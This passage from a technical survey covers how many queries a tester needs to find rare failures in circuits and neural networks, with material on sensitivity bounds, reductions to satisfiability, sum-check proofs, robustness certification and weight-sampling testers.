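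To prove this, suppose that F holds for f, and run the tester on f. It accepts with some probability p, which is at least 2/3. Now take a sensitive row i and let fᵢ be f with that row changed. Whenever the tester accepts f without querying row i, it would have received the same answers from fᵢ and wrongly accepted it, so this happens with probability at most 1/3. The tester therefore accepts f and queries row i with probability at least p − 1/3. Adding this up over all k sensitive rows gives at least k(p − 1/3). If the tester never makes more than T queries, the sum is also at most pT. Hence

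T ≥ k(1 − 1/(3p)) ≥ k/2.

If F fails for f and holds for the changed functions, the same argument works with acceptance and rejection swapped.

Impagliazzo and colleagues give the bound as 2k/3, which is right for a tester that never errs on f itself (p = 1) but slightly too high for one that may err on any function with probability 1/3. For the claim "no input fails", querying half of the inputs is exactly enough. The tester queries a random half and rejects if it finds a failure. If it finds none, it accepts with probability 2/3. When a single input fails, the tester finds it with probability 1/2 and otherwise rejects with probability 1/3, so it rejects with total probability 1/2 + (1/2)(1/3) = 2/3. The smaller constant does not affect their conclusions.

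A tester cannot avoid the bound by using the size limit. XORing f with a point function changes one row of f's truth table and adds at most 2n + 3 gates. So if f is small, every fᵢ is nearly as small.

### Every property of the failure count

For "no input fails", the lemma applies to the function that always outputs 0. All 2^n rows are sensitive, so the tester needs 2^(n−1) queries, twice the number given by Wu and colleagues' counting theorem.

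For "at most M inputs fail", the improvement is much larger. If a circuit fails on an interval of exactly M inputs, one more failure anywhere else makes the claim false, so 2^n − M rows are sensitive. With n = 128 and M = 1,000, the tester needs about 1.7 × 10^38 queries, some 2,000 times the earlier figure. It needs more because it must distinguish M failures from M + 1, whereas in the earlier argument it had to distinguish no failures from M + 1.

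The same reasoning covers every nontrivial property that depends only on the failure count C(f). For some K, such a property holds for exactly one of the counts K − 1 and K. If K is at least half of 2^n, we consider a function with K failures, where repairing any failure changes whether the property holds. If K is smaller, we consider a function with K − 1 failures, where adding a failure on any other row does the same. In both cases, at least half of all rows are sensitive. The function can also have a small circuit, because we can choose it to fail on exactly the inputs below some threshold, and comparing an input with a constant takes few gates. A tester therefore needs at least 2^(n−2) queries to decide whether the number of failures is even, or whether the function outputs 1 on exactly half of its inputs.

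The result also applies to claims about the fraction of inputs that fail, if the cutoff is exact. On 64-bit inputs, deciding whether at most 1% fail takes about 9 × 10^18 queries, because the tester would have to detect a single failure above a limit of roughly 10^17. With a thousand random tests, a tester can distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 2% about nine times in ten. A thousand tests are enough only because either verdict is acceptable for rates between 1% and 2%.

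### Turning a reader into a search for failures

Suppose now that the hypothesis fails for some property F. An efficient white-box test A decides F from the diagram, but F has high sensitivity k at a function f with a small circuit. Impagliazzo and colleagues show how to use A to solve circuit satisfiability. Given any circuit C on n bits, the method looks for an input where C outputs 1, here called a solution, in three steps:

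1. Isolate one solution. Add random conditions to C, each requiring the XOR of some randomly chosen input bits to have a particular value. Each condition removes about half of the solutions, so with the right number of conditions, exactly one is likely to remain. Since nobody knows the right number in advance, the method produces n circuits with different numbers of conditions. By a theorem of Valiant and Vazirani, if C has a solution, then at least one of these circuits has exactly one solution with probability at least 1/2.
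2. Shift it at random. Draw a random string r and replace each of these circuits, C′(x), with C′(x ⊕ r). A single solution a moves to a ⊕ r, which is a uniformly random row.
3. XOR it into f. Give A the circuit for f(x) ⊕ C′(x ⊕ r) and compare its verdict with its verdict on f.

If C has no solution, step 3 leaves f unchanged and the verdict stays the same. If C′ has one solution, exactly one random row of f changes, and the verdict changes with probability k/2^n, the chance that the row is sensitive.

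For example, let C compare the correct majority circuit with the one that has the missing gate, so that C outputs 1 only on 101. Let F be the property "at most four inputs give 1", and let f be the three-bit majority function, which outputs 1 on exactly four inputs. The sensitive rows of f are the other four: 000, 001, 010 and 100. With r = 100, the solution moves to 001, the function outputs 1 on five inputs, and A's verdict changes. With r = 010, the solution moves to 111, the count falls to three, and the verdict stays the same. Four of the eight values of r move the solution to a sensitive row and so reveal it.

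The method applies A only to whole circuits and does not depend on how A works. It needs a circuit for f for each number of input bits. Someone must supply these circuits, which theorists call advice. With them built in, the conclusion is that satisfiability has small circuits, which is slightly weaker than saying that one efficient algorithm solves it for all input sizes.

### What the reduction proves

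For properties of the failure count, at least half of the rows are sensitive, so each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/4 and a few repetitions are enough. An efficient way to decide any such property from the diagram would therefore give polynomial-size circuits for satisfiability. Chapman and Williams state that, when the testers are polynomial-size circuits, the Black-Box Hypothesis holds for all properties of the failure count if and only if satisfiability has no polynomial-size circuits. Most researchers expect that it has none. If they are right, reading the diagram does not make it feasible to answer any question about the exact number of failures for circuits in general.

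If F is less sensitive, each attempt is less likely to succeed. With n = 64 and k = 2^48, the random row is sensitive about once in 65,000 attempts. Repeating the method until it succeeds would still take far fewer than 2^64 runs, but the time needed grows exponentially with n. Impagliazzo and colleagues reduce this time with a technique by Paturi and Pudlák. It turns the question of whether the method succeeds for some random choices into a new satisfiability question with far fewer input bits, about 21 here, and applies the method to that question. The chance of success rises to about one in 40, but the circuit becomes larger because it now contains the whole method.

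They repeat this step to prove that if the sensitivity is exponential in n and f has a subexponential-size circuit, then satisfiability also has subexponential-size circuits. Such circuits would contradict a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that satisfiability takes time 2^(αn) for some α > 0, even for formulas of a simple form. Williams reports that most researchers believe it.

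A much lower sensitivity is enough when the property is monotone, meaning that changing rows from 0 to 1 can change the verdict in only one direction. Suppose F holds for f but fails if any of k particular rows changes from 1 to 0. To test a circuit C with only log₂ k input bits, the method randomly assigns each row of f to one of C's k inputs and sets the row to 0 if C outputs 1 on that input. If C has a solution, at least one of the k sensitive rows changes with probability at least 1/2. Other rows may change too, but only from 1 to 0, so they cannot make F hold again. For such properties, any sensitivity that grows faster than every polynomial in n leads to subexponential circuits for satisfiability.

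Impagliazzo and colleagues also consider whether the function computed by a given circuit has a circuit below some size, a property that matters for the size limits in earlier sections. Their reduction takes a circuit C(x) and forms C(x) AND h(y), where h is a random function on a few extra bits y. If C has no solution, the result is always 0 and a tiny circuit computes it. If C has a solution, fixing x to that solution leaves h, and nearly all functions like h need many gates. An efficient test for whether a smaller circuit exists would therefore solve satisfiability.

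"Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?" conjectures that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false exactly when satisfiability is easy. The paper proves this only for certain kinds of counterexamples, and a property might be hard to decide from queries without being highly sensitive at any function with a small circuit.

### The sensitivity theorem of 2019

In 2017 nobody knew whether a property could need many queries and still have low sensitivity at every truth table. Hao Huang ruled this out in 2019 by proving the sensitivity conjecture, that the number of queries is at most some fixed power of the sensitivity. Combined with earlier results, his theorem implies that if deciding a property takes Q queries on the hardest truth table, then its sensitivity at some truth table is at least about the sixth root of Q, which is exponential in n if Q is.

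A counterexample could still escape the reduction in another way, because the truth table at which the property is so sensitive may have no small circuit. The reduction must include a circuit for that truth table, and if the circuit has close to 2^n gates, trying every input is faster than using the reduction.

Huang's theorem requires a property that is defined on all truth tables, so considering only those with small circuits does not solve the problem. On a restricted set, sensitivity may not explain how many queries are needed. Suppose the box contains either a function with no failures or one with 2,001 consecutive failures. Changing a single row cannot turn one into the other, so the sensitivity within this set is 0. Yet by the counting theorem, telling them apart takes more than 2^n/8,004 queries.

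Impagliazzo and colleagues left open whether their conjecture follows from the sensitivity conjecture. Huang has since proved the sensitivity conjecture, but the proof does not answer that question. For monotone properties, where the link between queries and sensitivity was already known, they had reached a weaker conclusion. Either the sensitive functions have small circuits for infinitely many n, in which case satisfiability has subexponential circuits for infinitely many n, or an efficient program can recognize truth tables that have no small circuit. They show that such a program would place every problem with an efficient randomized algorithm in NP, a containment nobody has proved.

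### Circuits that are easy to read

For some restricted kinds of circuit, reading the diagram helps enormously, and the proof needs no unproved assumption. Impagliazzo and colleagues give read-once branching programs as an example. Such a program is a diagram in which each node reads one input bit and has one arrow for 0 and one for 1. Every path ends at an output of 0 or 1, and no path reads the same bit twice.

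A tester who can read the program can find out whether it ever outputs 1 by looking for a path from the start to an output of 1. No bit occurs twice on a path, so the choices along it never contradict each other, and every such path matches at least one input. The search takes time proportional to the size of the program. The point function for any 64-bit input has a program with just 64 nodes, one for each bit, but a black-box tester still needs 2^63 queries.

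The tester can also count the failures in one pass. They work backwards from the outputs, labelling each node with the average of the labels at the ends of its two arrows. Each label is the fraction of settings of the unread bits that lead to 1. For the failure function of the faulty majority circuit, the program reads x₁, x₂ and x₃ in turn and outputs 0 as soon as one differs from the pattern 1, 0, 1. The last node is labelled 1/2, the middle one 1/4 and the first 1/8, so one of the eight inputs fails. The binary decision diagrams used to check the Pentium's division method are closely related to these programs. But some small circuits have only exponentially large read-once programs.

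Single threshold gates show the same contrast (see the previous section). The hypothesis holds for monotone read-once formulas because a tester can learn the whole formula from few queries.

| Kind of system | Reading the diagram to see whether it ever outputs 1 | Using only queries |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits in general | no known method much faster than 2^n steps | 2^(n−1) queries |
| Read-once branching programs | one search of the diagram | 2^(n−1) queries |
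| Single threshold gates | one addition of the positive weights | 2^(n−1) queries |
| Monotone read-once formulas | one evaluation | one query |

Even a slightly faster satisfiability algorithm for general circuits would be a major result. Williams proved that if an algorithm could decide satisfiability for all polynomial-size circuits faster than 2^n by more than any polynomial factor, then some problem in NEXP would have no polynomial-size circuits. NEXP is like NP but allows exponentially long proofs and exponential time to check them. It seems almost obvious that NEXP contains such a problem, but nobody has proved it. Williams found a fast enough algorithm for constant-depth circuits that may include gates for counting modulo a fixed number, and used it to prove that some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits of that kind.

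### Testers too weak to read

Another approach restricts the tester and keeps the circuits general. Chapman and Williams model the white-box tester as a circuit that receives the description of another circuit as a string of bits. In their main example, the tester is an AC0 circuit, which has polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates in a fixed number of layers and allows any number of inputs to each AND and OR gate. They prove that the Black-Box Hypothesis holds for such testers, because these testers can decide only trivial properties of the computed function, those that depend only on the number of input bits.

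The proof resembles the one for Rice's theorem. Suppose an AC0 tester could decide a property that some circuit G has and the zero function lacks. Take any string y and write down the circuit

D(x) = G(x) AND (the parity of y),

with y built in as constants. If y contains an odd number of 1s, D computes the same function as G and has the property. Otherwise D always outputs 0 and lacks it. The tester's verdict on D is therefore the parity of y. Writing down D takes no real computation, because only the constants depend on y and each of them is a single bit of y. So the tester would compute parity, and AC0 circuits of polynomial size provably cannot do that.

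This proves a black-box hypothesis, but it has little bearing on engineers with ordinary computers. An AC0 tester fails because it cannot evaluate the circuit it receives. It cannot tell from the description whether the circuit outputs 0 on the all-zero input, but it could find out with one black-box query, so black-box access is more useful here than the description.

Chapman and Williams prove similar results for other pairs of circuits and testers. For example, a tester with d − 1 layers can decide only trivial properties of circuits with d layers. They also study nondeterministic circuits, which have auxiliary inputs and accept x if some setting of those inputs produces a 1. They prove that for these circuits, with polynomial-size circuits as testers, the hypothesis holds if and only if some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits. Evaluating a nondeterministic circuit on one input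 is already a satisfiability problem, so it is about as hard as searching the circuit. Their method does not yet extend to ordinary circuits because these are easy to evaluate but appear hard to search.

### Letting someone else count

Computing C(f) from the diagram is called model counting. It is at least as hard as satisfiability, because a circuit is satisfiable exactly when its count is not zero. But a tester with the diagram can leave the counting to a powerful but untrusted prover. In the sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, the prover states the value of C(f) and convinces the tester that it is correct, even though the tester could not have computed it.

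The protocol first turns the circuit into a polynomial P. In *Lecture Notes 22*, from Boston University, x AND y becomes xy, NOT x becomes 1 − x, and x OR y becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). P agrees with f on all inputs made of 0s and 1s, so C(f) is the sum of P over those inputs. P also has values at other numbers, and the verifier uses these values to catch a lying prover. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p larger than 2^n.

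*Lecture 4*, a set of slides from Georgetown University, describes the rounds. The prover claims that the sum is S and sends a one-variable polynomial g₁, which should equal the sum of P over x₂, …, xₙ with x₁ left open. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = S, picks a random number r₁ and sends it to the prover. The prover must then show that the sum with x₁ = r₁ equals g₁(r₁), a claim of the same kind with one fewer variable. After n rounds no sum remains, and the verifier computes P(r₁, …, rₙ) from the formula and compares it with the last value claimed.

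For the faulty majority circuit, P is x₁(1 − x₂)x₃. Here is an honest run that shows C(f) = 1, with p = 97:

| Round | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Random number | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0 + 1 = 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5(1 − X) | 5 + 0 = 5 | 8 | −35 |
| 3 | −35X | 0 − 35 = −35 | 10 | −350 |

The verifier then computes P(5, 8, 10) = 5 × (−7) × 10 = −350, which matches.

Suppose instead that the prover claims there are no failures. The correct polynomial X no longer passes the check in round 1, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so the prover has to send another polynomial, such as 1 − 2X. Modulo 97, this agrees with X only at 65. Unless the verifier happens to pick 65, the prover enters the next round with another false claim. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so the prover avoids being caught with probability at most d/p in each round,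 and at most 3/97 over all three rounds.

Translating a circuit directly can produce a polynomial of enormous degree, because the degree can double at every layer. The standard remedy is to give each gate its own variable and multiply together one factor per gate, which is 1 if the gate's value is correct and 0 otherwise. Each input then has exactly one correct setting of the gate variables, so the count stays the same. With 10,000 gates and 64 input bits, the protocol takes about 10,000 rounds, and the degrees in all the variables add up to at most 30,001. If p is about 2^128, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below 10^−34. The prover sends less than a megabyte, and the verifier does a modest number of arithmetic operations per gate.

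Goldreich, in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, notes that provers in the original constructions need strategies of high complexity, which limits the constructions' practical use. A direct calculation sums over all settings of the remaining variables, and the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of those variables. The protocol lets the verifier check the answer without trusting the prover, but the prover still has to compute it.

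### A prover cannot replace the diagram

The verifier in the sum-check protocol uses the circuit only at the end, to evaluate the polynomial P at a point whose coordinates are random numbers. A verifier with only the box cannot do this, because the box accepts only 0s and 1s. This verifier could define a suitable polynomial from the truth table alone, but its value at a random point almost always depends on every row, so computing it takes all 2^n queries.

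Aaronson (2005) points out in *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* that no protocol lets a prover convince a verifier with only query access that a function is zero everywhere. Suppose an honest prover can convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3 when the box never fails. Replace the box with one that fails on a single input, and let a dishonest prover send the same messages. Unless the verifier queries that input, they see no difference and accept as before. Soundness requires that this happen with probability at most 1/3, whichever input fails. The calculation from the sensitivity lemma then applies without change, and the verifier needs at least 2^(n−1) queries. This bound holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power or other provers cooperate with the first.

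A prover can easily show that a failure exists by naming a failing input, which the verifier then queries. To show that no failure exists, the prover could hand over a circuit diagram and prove by sum-check that the circuit in the diagram never fails. But the verifier would still have to establish that the box and the diagram agree on every input, which is again a claim that no input fails.

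## ReLU networks seen only through their answers

The query bound for small circuits also applies to neural networks, because a network can compute the same function as a circuit using at most one unit per gate. A unit in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative values with 0.

### From gates to units

On inputs that are 0 or 1, the three gates become

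- x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- NOT x = 1 − x
- x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

The AND unit is positive only when x + y = 2, and the unit inside OR only when x + y = 0. NOT takes no unit of its own, because the next unit can absorb 1 − x into its weights and constant. A circuit of size s therefore becomes a network with at most s units, and all its weights and constants are −1, 0 or 1. The four-gate majority circuit, for example, becomes

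- u₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- u₂ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − u₂)
- output = 1 − ReLU(1 − u₁ − u₃)

The count applies to networks in which a unit can take input from the network's inputs and any earlier unit. A network with strict layers needs extra units to pass values from one layer to the next, which they can do because ReLU(v) = v when v is 0 or 1.

This translation supplies the proof for ReLU networks on Boolean inputs that Wu and colleagues expected but did not give. The functions in their argument need at most 2n gates, so networks with 2n units can compute the zero function and every failing interval. These networks output exactly 0 or 1, so a tester who sees the numerical output learns no more than one who sees a bit. The earlier figures for circuits with 128 input bits therefore also hold for networks with 256 units.

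### Four units for an interval

Units can add numbers, which gates cannot do directly, so a network can compute an interval with far fewer units than a circuit needs gates. Let v = Σ 2^i xᵢ be the number that the input bits spell out. For n = 8 and the failing interval from 100 to 102, four hidden units are enough:

ReLU(v − 99) − ReLU(v − 100) − ReLU(v − 102) + ReLU(v − 103)

| v | ReLU(v − 99) | ReLU(v − 100) | ReLU(v − 102) | ReLU(v − 103) | output |
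|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 102 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 103 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 255 | 156 | 155 | 153 | 152 | 0 |

The first two units raise the output from 0 to 1 just before the interval, and the other two lower it back to 0 just after. The constants set the interval, and the network has four units regardless of the number of input bits.

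The weights become very large as the number of input bits grows. The largest is 128 for eight input bits and about 1.7 × 10^38 for 128 bits. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only 24 significant binary digits, so in that format v is no longer exact beyond 24 input bits, and rounding would erase a short interval. The gate-by-gate network avoids this problem by using only small weights, but it needs up to 2n units.

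One hidden unit with small weights is enough to make a network fail on a whole block of inputs. To fail on the 2,048 inputs that share a certain pattern in their first 117 bits, the unit can count how many of those bits match the pattern and subtract 116. The result is 1 for a complete match and at most 0 otherwise. The weights are all 1 or −1. The query bound for M = 1,000 therefore holds even for networks with one hidden unit.

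### Queries that are not bits

A network accepts any numbers as inputs, so a tester may be able to query it with values other than 0 and 1. This can help enormously. The unit

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

outputs 1 on 101 and 0 on every other Boolean input. On the input (3, 0, 0) it outputs 2, on (0, 3, 0) it outputs 0, and on (0, 0, 3) it outputs 2 again, which reveals the pattern 101. In general, a tester who knows that the network has this form can find the failing input with n queries, each with the value n in one position and 0 elsewhere. If all the answers are 0, one more query, with 0 in every position, settles whether there is a failure at all.

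But this works only because of the form of the network. Another small network computes the same point function and gives such queries nothing to find. For a failing input a, let yᵢ be xᵢ where aᵢ = 0 and 1 − xᵢ where aᵢ = 1. The network computes the largest of the yᵢ, using max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p) repeatedly, and then outputs

ReLU(1 − 2 × largest yᵢ).

This takes n units with small weights. The output is positive only if every yᵢ is below 1/2, so rounding each xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1 must give a. Each query can therefore get a positive answer for only one a. Since the failure can be at any of 2^n positions, the argument behind the counting theorem applies unchanged. Even a tester who can query with arbitrary real numbers needs more than 2^(n−2) queries to determine whether such a network ever fails.

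### Transformers

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens. Each of its layers has an attention step, which forms weighted averages over the positions in the sequence, and a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. If the feed-forward networks use ReLU, and if we ignore the rescaling steps that practical transformers also contain, two layers can compute any point function on n tokens that are each 0 or 1:

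1. The transformer stores aᵢ in the vector that it adds to every token at position i. The first feed-forward network computes ReLU(xᵢ + aᵢ − 1) + ReLU(1 − xᵢ − aᵢ), which is 1 if the token equals aᵢ and 0 if not.
2. The second attention step averages these values over all positions. The average is 1 if every token matches and at most 1 − 1/n otherwise.
3. The last feed-forward network computes ReLU(n × average − (n − 1)), which is 1 for a complete match and 0 otherwise.

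The arithmetic must be precise enough to distinguish 1 from 1 − 1/n, which takes about log₂ n bits, or 7 bits for 128 tokens. The query bound for a single failing input then holds for these simplified transformers. The bound also extends to failing blocks, because a position with a stored value of 1/2 contributes 1/2 whichever token appears there.

This construction does not let a transformer simulate every small circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that if a transformer's precision grows logarithmically with input length, threshold circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can compute whatever it computes in one pass. Many researchers believe that some small circuits have no such equivalent. Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma proved in 2024 that a transformer that writes T steps before its answer can compute anything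 a circuit of size T can, even with constant precision, if its internal vectors have on the order of log n entries for inputs of length n. A tester who could read those steps might see the values of individual gates, which black-box access does not allow.

None of this shows that training produces such networks. Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, trained ordinary feed-forward networks to complete truth tables. The networks were about as accurate as a model built from logic gates, but only about 10% of their hidden units took at most two values over all Boolean inputs. In a network translated gate by gate, every unit takes at most two values. So trained networks are quite different inside from translated circuits, but this is weak evidence about rare failures, because the first unit of the interval network above takes 157 different values and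 the network still fails on exactly three inputs.

### Continuous inputs and the grid

Many networks take continuous inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. No finite set of queries covers them all, so a tester needs an assumption that links the outputs at nearby inputs. A common one is a known Lipschitz constant L, which means that the output changes by at most Lh if no coordinate of the input changes by more than h.

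Suppose the system has d inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs a failure score. The tester wants to distinguish a system that scores 0 everywhere from one that scores 1 or more somewhere. They divide each axis into k equal parts and query the centre of each of the k^d cells. In every coordinate, an input is at most 1/(2k) from the centre of its cell. If some input scores at least 1, the centre of its cell scores at least 1 − L/(2k), which is positive as long as k is greater than L/2. The tester can therefore settle the question with

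(⌊L/2⌋ + 1)^d

queries, where ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down.

A tester who must be certain cannot use fewer queries. For any point p, there is a function that equals 1 at p, falls with slope L in every direction, and is 0 at distance 1/L and beyond, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. If each coordinate of p is a multiple of 2/L, there are (⌊L/2⌋ + 1)^d choices for p, and the regions where these functions are positive do not overlap. A tester who skips one region cannot rule out a failure there. A randomized tester who may err with probability 1/3 needs at least half as many queries, by the calculation from the sensitivity lemma.

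| Lipschitz constant | 3 inputs | 10 inputs | 784 inputs (a 28 × 28 image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | about 10^236 |
| 10 | 216 | 60 million | about 10^610 |
| 100 | 132,651 | 1.2 × 10^17 | about 10^1,339 |

If the Lipschitz constant L is below 2, one query at the center of the cube is enough. At L = 2, 2^d queries are needed, one for each corner. The point-function network that is hard to detect with real-valued queries has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 2, so a fairly gentle slope is enough to restore the full bound for Boolean inputs.

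The tester also has to know L, and queries cannot establish it. The answers at two points give a lower bound on L, but the function may be steeper elsewhere. Someone with the weights can calculate an upper bound by finding the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit in each layer and multiplying these sums together. This bound can be far too high. For the eight-bit interval network it is 255 × 4 = 1,020, while the true constant is 255. Even with the true constant, the grid takes 128^8 (about 7 × 10^16) queries, although the network has only 256 Boolean inputs.

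### Certifying robustness from labels

A tester may not need to cover the whole input space. Evaluators of image classifiers, for example, often ask whether a small change to a typical image can change its label. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies a certifier who sees only labels and wants to estimate a classifier's robust loss. This is the probability that, for a random input x, the classifier gives some permitted perturbation of x (possibly x itself) a label other than x's correct one. A claim about robust loss combines the two kinds of global claim, because it allows a fraction of the sampled inputs to be vulnerable but counts an input as safe only if all its permitted perturbations get the correct label.

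A class of classifiers is certifiable in their sense if the number of samples and queries needed depends only on the desired accuracy and confidence, not on which classifier in the class is tested or how the inputs are distributed.

Their main example is the class of half-planes, which label the points on one side of a line 1 and those on the other side 0. Whether the class is certifiable depends on the shape of the permitted perturbations:

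- If the horizontal and vertical shifts may add up to at most 1, the permitted points form a diamond around x. If x and the four corners of the diamond all have the same label, then so does every point in the diamond, because they all lie on the same side of the line. Five queries per sampled point settle the matter. With 738 samples, and so 3,690 queries, the estimate is within 0.05 of the robust loss with 95% confidence.
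- If x may move a distance of at most 1 in any direction, the permitted points form a disc. No finite number of queries is enough, because the line might just touch the edge of the disc or just miss it.

Ashtiani and colleagues prove the second result only for deterministic certifiers and leave randomized ones to future work, but Yao's principle extends the result to them. Suppose all the probability is on a single input x, the line's direction is random, and a coin toss decides whether the line lies a tiny distance η inside or outside the edge of the disc. A deterministic plan with T queries has fewer than 2^T possible query points over all its branches. If η is small enough, almost certainly none of these points lie between the line's two possible positions. The plan then reaches the same verdict in both cases and is wrong about half the time. This impossibility is stronger than the one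 for circuits, where 2^n queries always suffice.

Half-planes become certifiable again if the certifier is allowed a small tolerance γ. Its estimate then only has to lie between the robust loss for discs of radius 1 and the robust loss for discs of radius 1 + γ, give or take ε. The certifier queries the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. If the line cuts the inner disc, at least one corner has a different label from x, and any such corner lies within the outer disc. The number of corners grows only like 1/√γ, so 23 corners are enough for a tolerance of 1%, and 223 are enough for 0.01%.

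Tolerance does not help with point functions. If a classifier may label any single point of the plane 1 and everything else 0, a certifier who sees only zeros cannot tell whether that point is near x or far away. Yet this class is very simple by the usual measure in learning theory, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Its VC dimension is 1, because no classifier in it labels two points 1. ReLU networks have the same problem if their weights may be arbitrarily large, because a few units can then produce a spike too narrow for any fixed number of queries to find.

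In each of the positive examples, the labels of a fixed set of points around x determine whether x is vulnerable. Ashtiani and colleagues call this set of points a witness set. It resembles a certificate for one neighbourhood. They prove that a class is certifiable if every input has a finite witness set. They also show that, for a broad group of classes, if an attacker can always find an adversarial perturbation with a constant number of queries per input, then a learner needs only slightly more examples to learn a robust classifier than to learn an ordinary one.

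Another way to avoid the impossibility is to change the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to wrap any classifier in a program that adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most common label. If a label has probability p > 1/2 under noise with standard deviation σ, it remains the most probable label within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the distance is about 1.16. If 299 noisy copies of an input all get a label that the tester chose beforehand, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that p ≥ 0.99, however many input variables the classifier has. As with the self-correcting wrapper for parities, the guarantee covers the wrapper and not the box inside it. A classifier that fails at a single point still fails there, but the noise almost never hits that point.

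### Sampling the weights

The tester in Czumaj and Sohler's *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) reads some of the network's weights instead of its answers. The aim is to draw a conclusion about the function after reading only a small part of a large network.

The basic network has n Boolean inputs, one layer of m hidden ReLU units, and one output. The weights lie between −1 and 1, there are no bias terms, and the network outputs 1 if its final sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The tester must accept every network that always outputs 0 and reject every network that is (ε, δ)-far from doing so. A network is (ε, δ)-far if it still outputs 1 on more than a fraction δ of inputs after any change to up to a fraction ε of the weights in each layer.

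The tester picks some input and hidden units at random and reads all the weights between them, along with the weights from those hidden units to the output. It scales up the output of this small network, subtracts a safety margin, and accepts if the result is never positive. The proof shows that a network far from always outputting 0 has an input where its final sum is large, and that a random sample of units preserves large sums well enough for the tester to detect this.

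The number of weights the tester reads grows like 1/ε⁶, apart from logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the size of the network. Deciding exactly whether a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, even with three hidden units, so the gain in principle is large. The tester is not yet usable in practice, because for ε = 0.1 and an error probability of 1/3, the sample sizes in the proof come to about 10^22 weights, more than any existing network has. The proof's constants are probably far from the best possible, however.

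This distance is very different from a count of wrong inputs. The theorem requires δ to be at least e^(−n/16), which for n = 128 allows about 10^35 failing inputs, so a point function is never far from the zero function. A network can also be close to the zero function while differing from it on almost every input. For example, a network with 1,000 hidden units might have only one with a nonzero weight to the output, and all the weights into that unit might be 1. It then outputs 1 on every input except the one with all bits 0. But setting the nonzero output weight to 0 makes the network output 0 everywhere, so a tester with ε = 0.01 need not reject it.

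Czumaj and Sohler show that the distance is so coarse that, unless ε is very small, every network with one hidden layer is close to either the zero function or the OR of all its inputs. With 10,000 inputs, changing about 5% of the weights in each layer can make any such network agree with one of these two functions on 99% of input assignments. Both functions are monotone, so a tester for monotone functions can accept every such network without looking at it. Czumaj and Sohler compare this to graphs, where a few changes can make any large graph connected or disconnected.

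They also describe a network for which sampling weights is much more efficient than sampling inputs. It has a positive group of inputs and a negative group twice as large, and it outputs 1 when the positive group contains more than twice as many 1s as the negative group. With 51,200 inputs, of which 1,000 are in the positive group, it outputs 1 on a random input with probability below 10^−54. Yet the network is far from the zero function for ε = 2^−18, so the weight tester rejects it, at least in principle.

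However, the comparison uses random inputs, and a black-box tester can choose better ones. If exactly one input bit is 1 and that bit is in the positive group, the network outputs 1. About one bit in 51 is in that group, so roughly 150 queries, each with a single 1 in a random position, will find a failure with 95% probability. The example shows a weakness of uniform sampling but does not show that reading weights is better than choosing queries.

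Some of the testers extend to larger networks. For a constant number ℓ of hidden layers, the number of queries used to test for the zero function grows as 1/ε^(8ℓ), which is 10^24 for three layers and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. This number does not depend on the number of units if the layers are wide enough. Networks with several outputs are also testable if the target function gives the same output on every input except all zeros.

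The guarantees weaken if the tester must accept every network that always outputs 0, because the number of weights it has to read then grows at least in proportion to m. An unknown input distribution also makes the task harder, as it did for ANDs and threshold gates. If δ is measured under such a distribution, the tester needs at least on the order of n^(1−1/k) queries for every constant k, so the number of queries grows almost as fast as the number of inputs. Czumaj and Sohler leave open how to test networks with real-valued inputs, and how many weights a tester must read to tell whether a network depends on only a few of its inputs.

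## Verifying networks with the weights in hand

Czumaj and Sohler's tester reads only a small sample of a network's weights, so it can reach only a coarse conclusion. A verifier that reads all the weights can try to prove or disprove exact claims such as "no input fails", and can sometimes estimate how many inputs fail. This kind of verification is easiest to follow for binarized neural networks, which are Boolean circuits in another form. Every weight in them is 1 or −1, and every neuron outputs 0 or 1.

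### From a neuron to a count

A neuron in a binarized network outputs 1 exactly when

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0,

where each input xᵢ is 0 or 1, each weight wᵢ is 1 or −1, and b is an integer. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, turn this condition into a count. Since −xᵢ equals (NOT xᵢ) − 1, we can replace each input that has a negative weight with its negation and move the 1 to the other side. If r of the weights are −1, the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least

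k = r − b

of the resulting n terms are true. Such a condition is called a cardinality constraint. For example, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 ≥ 0 becomes "at least two of x₁, NOT x₂ and x₃ are true". A circuit can do this counting with a number of gates proportional to n.

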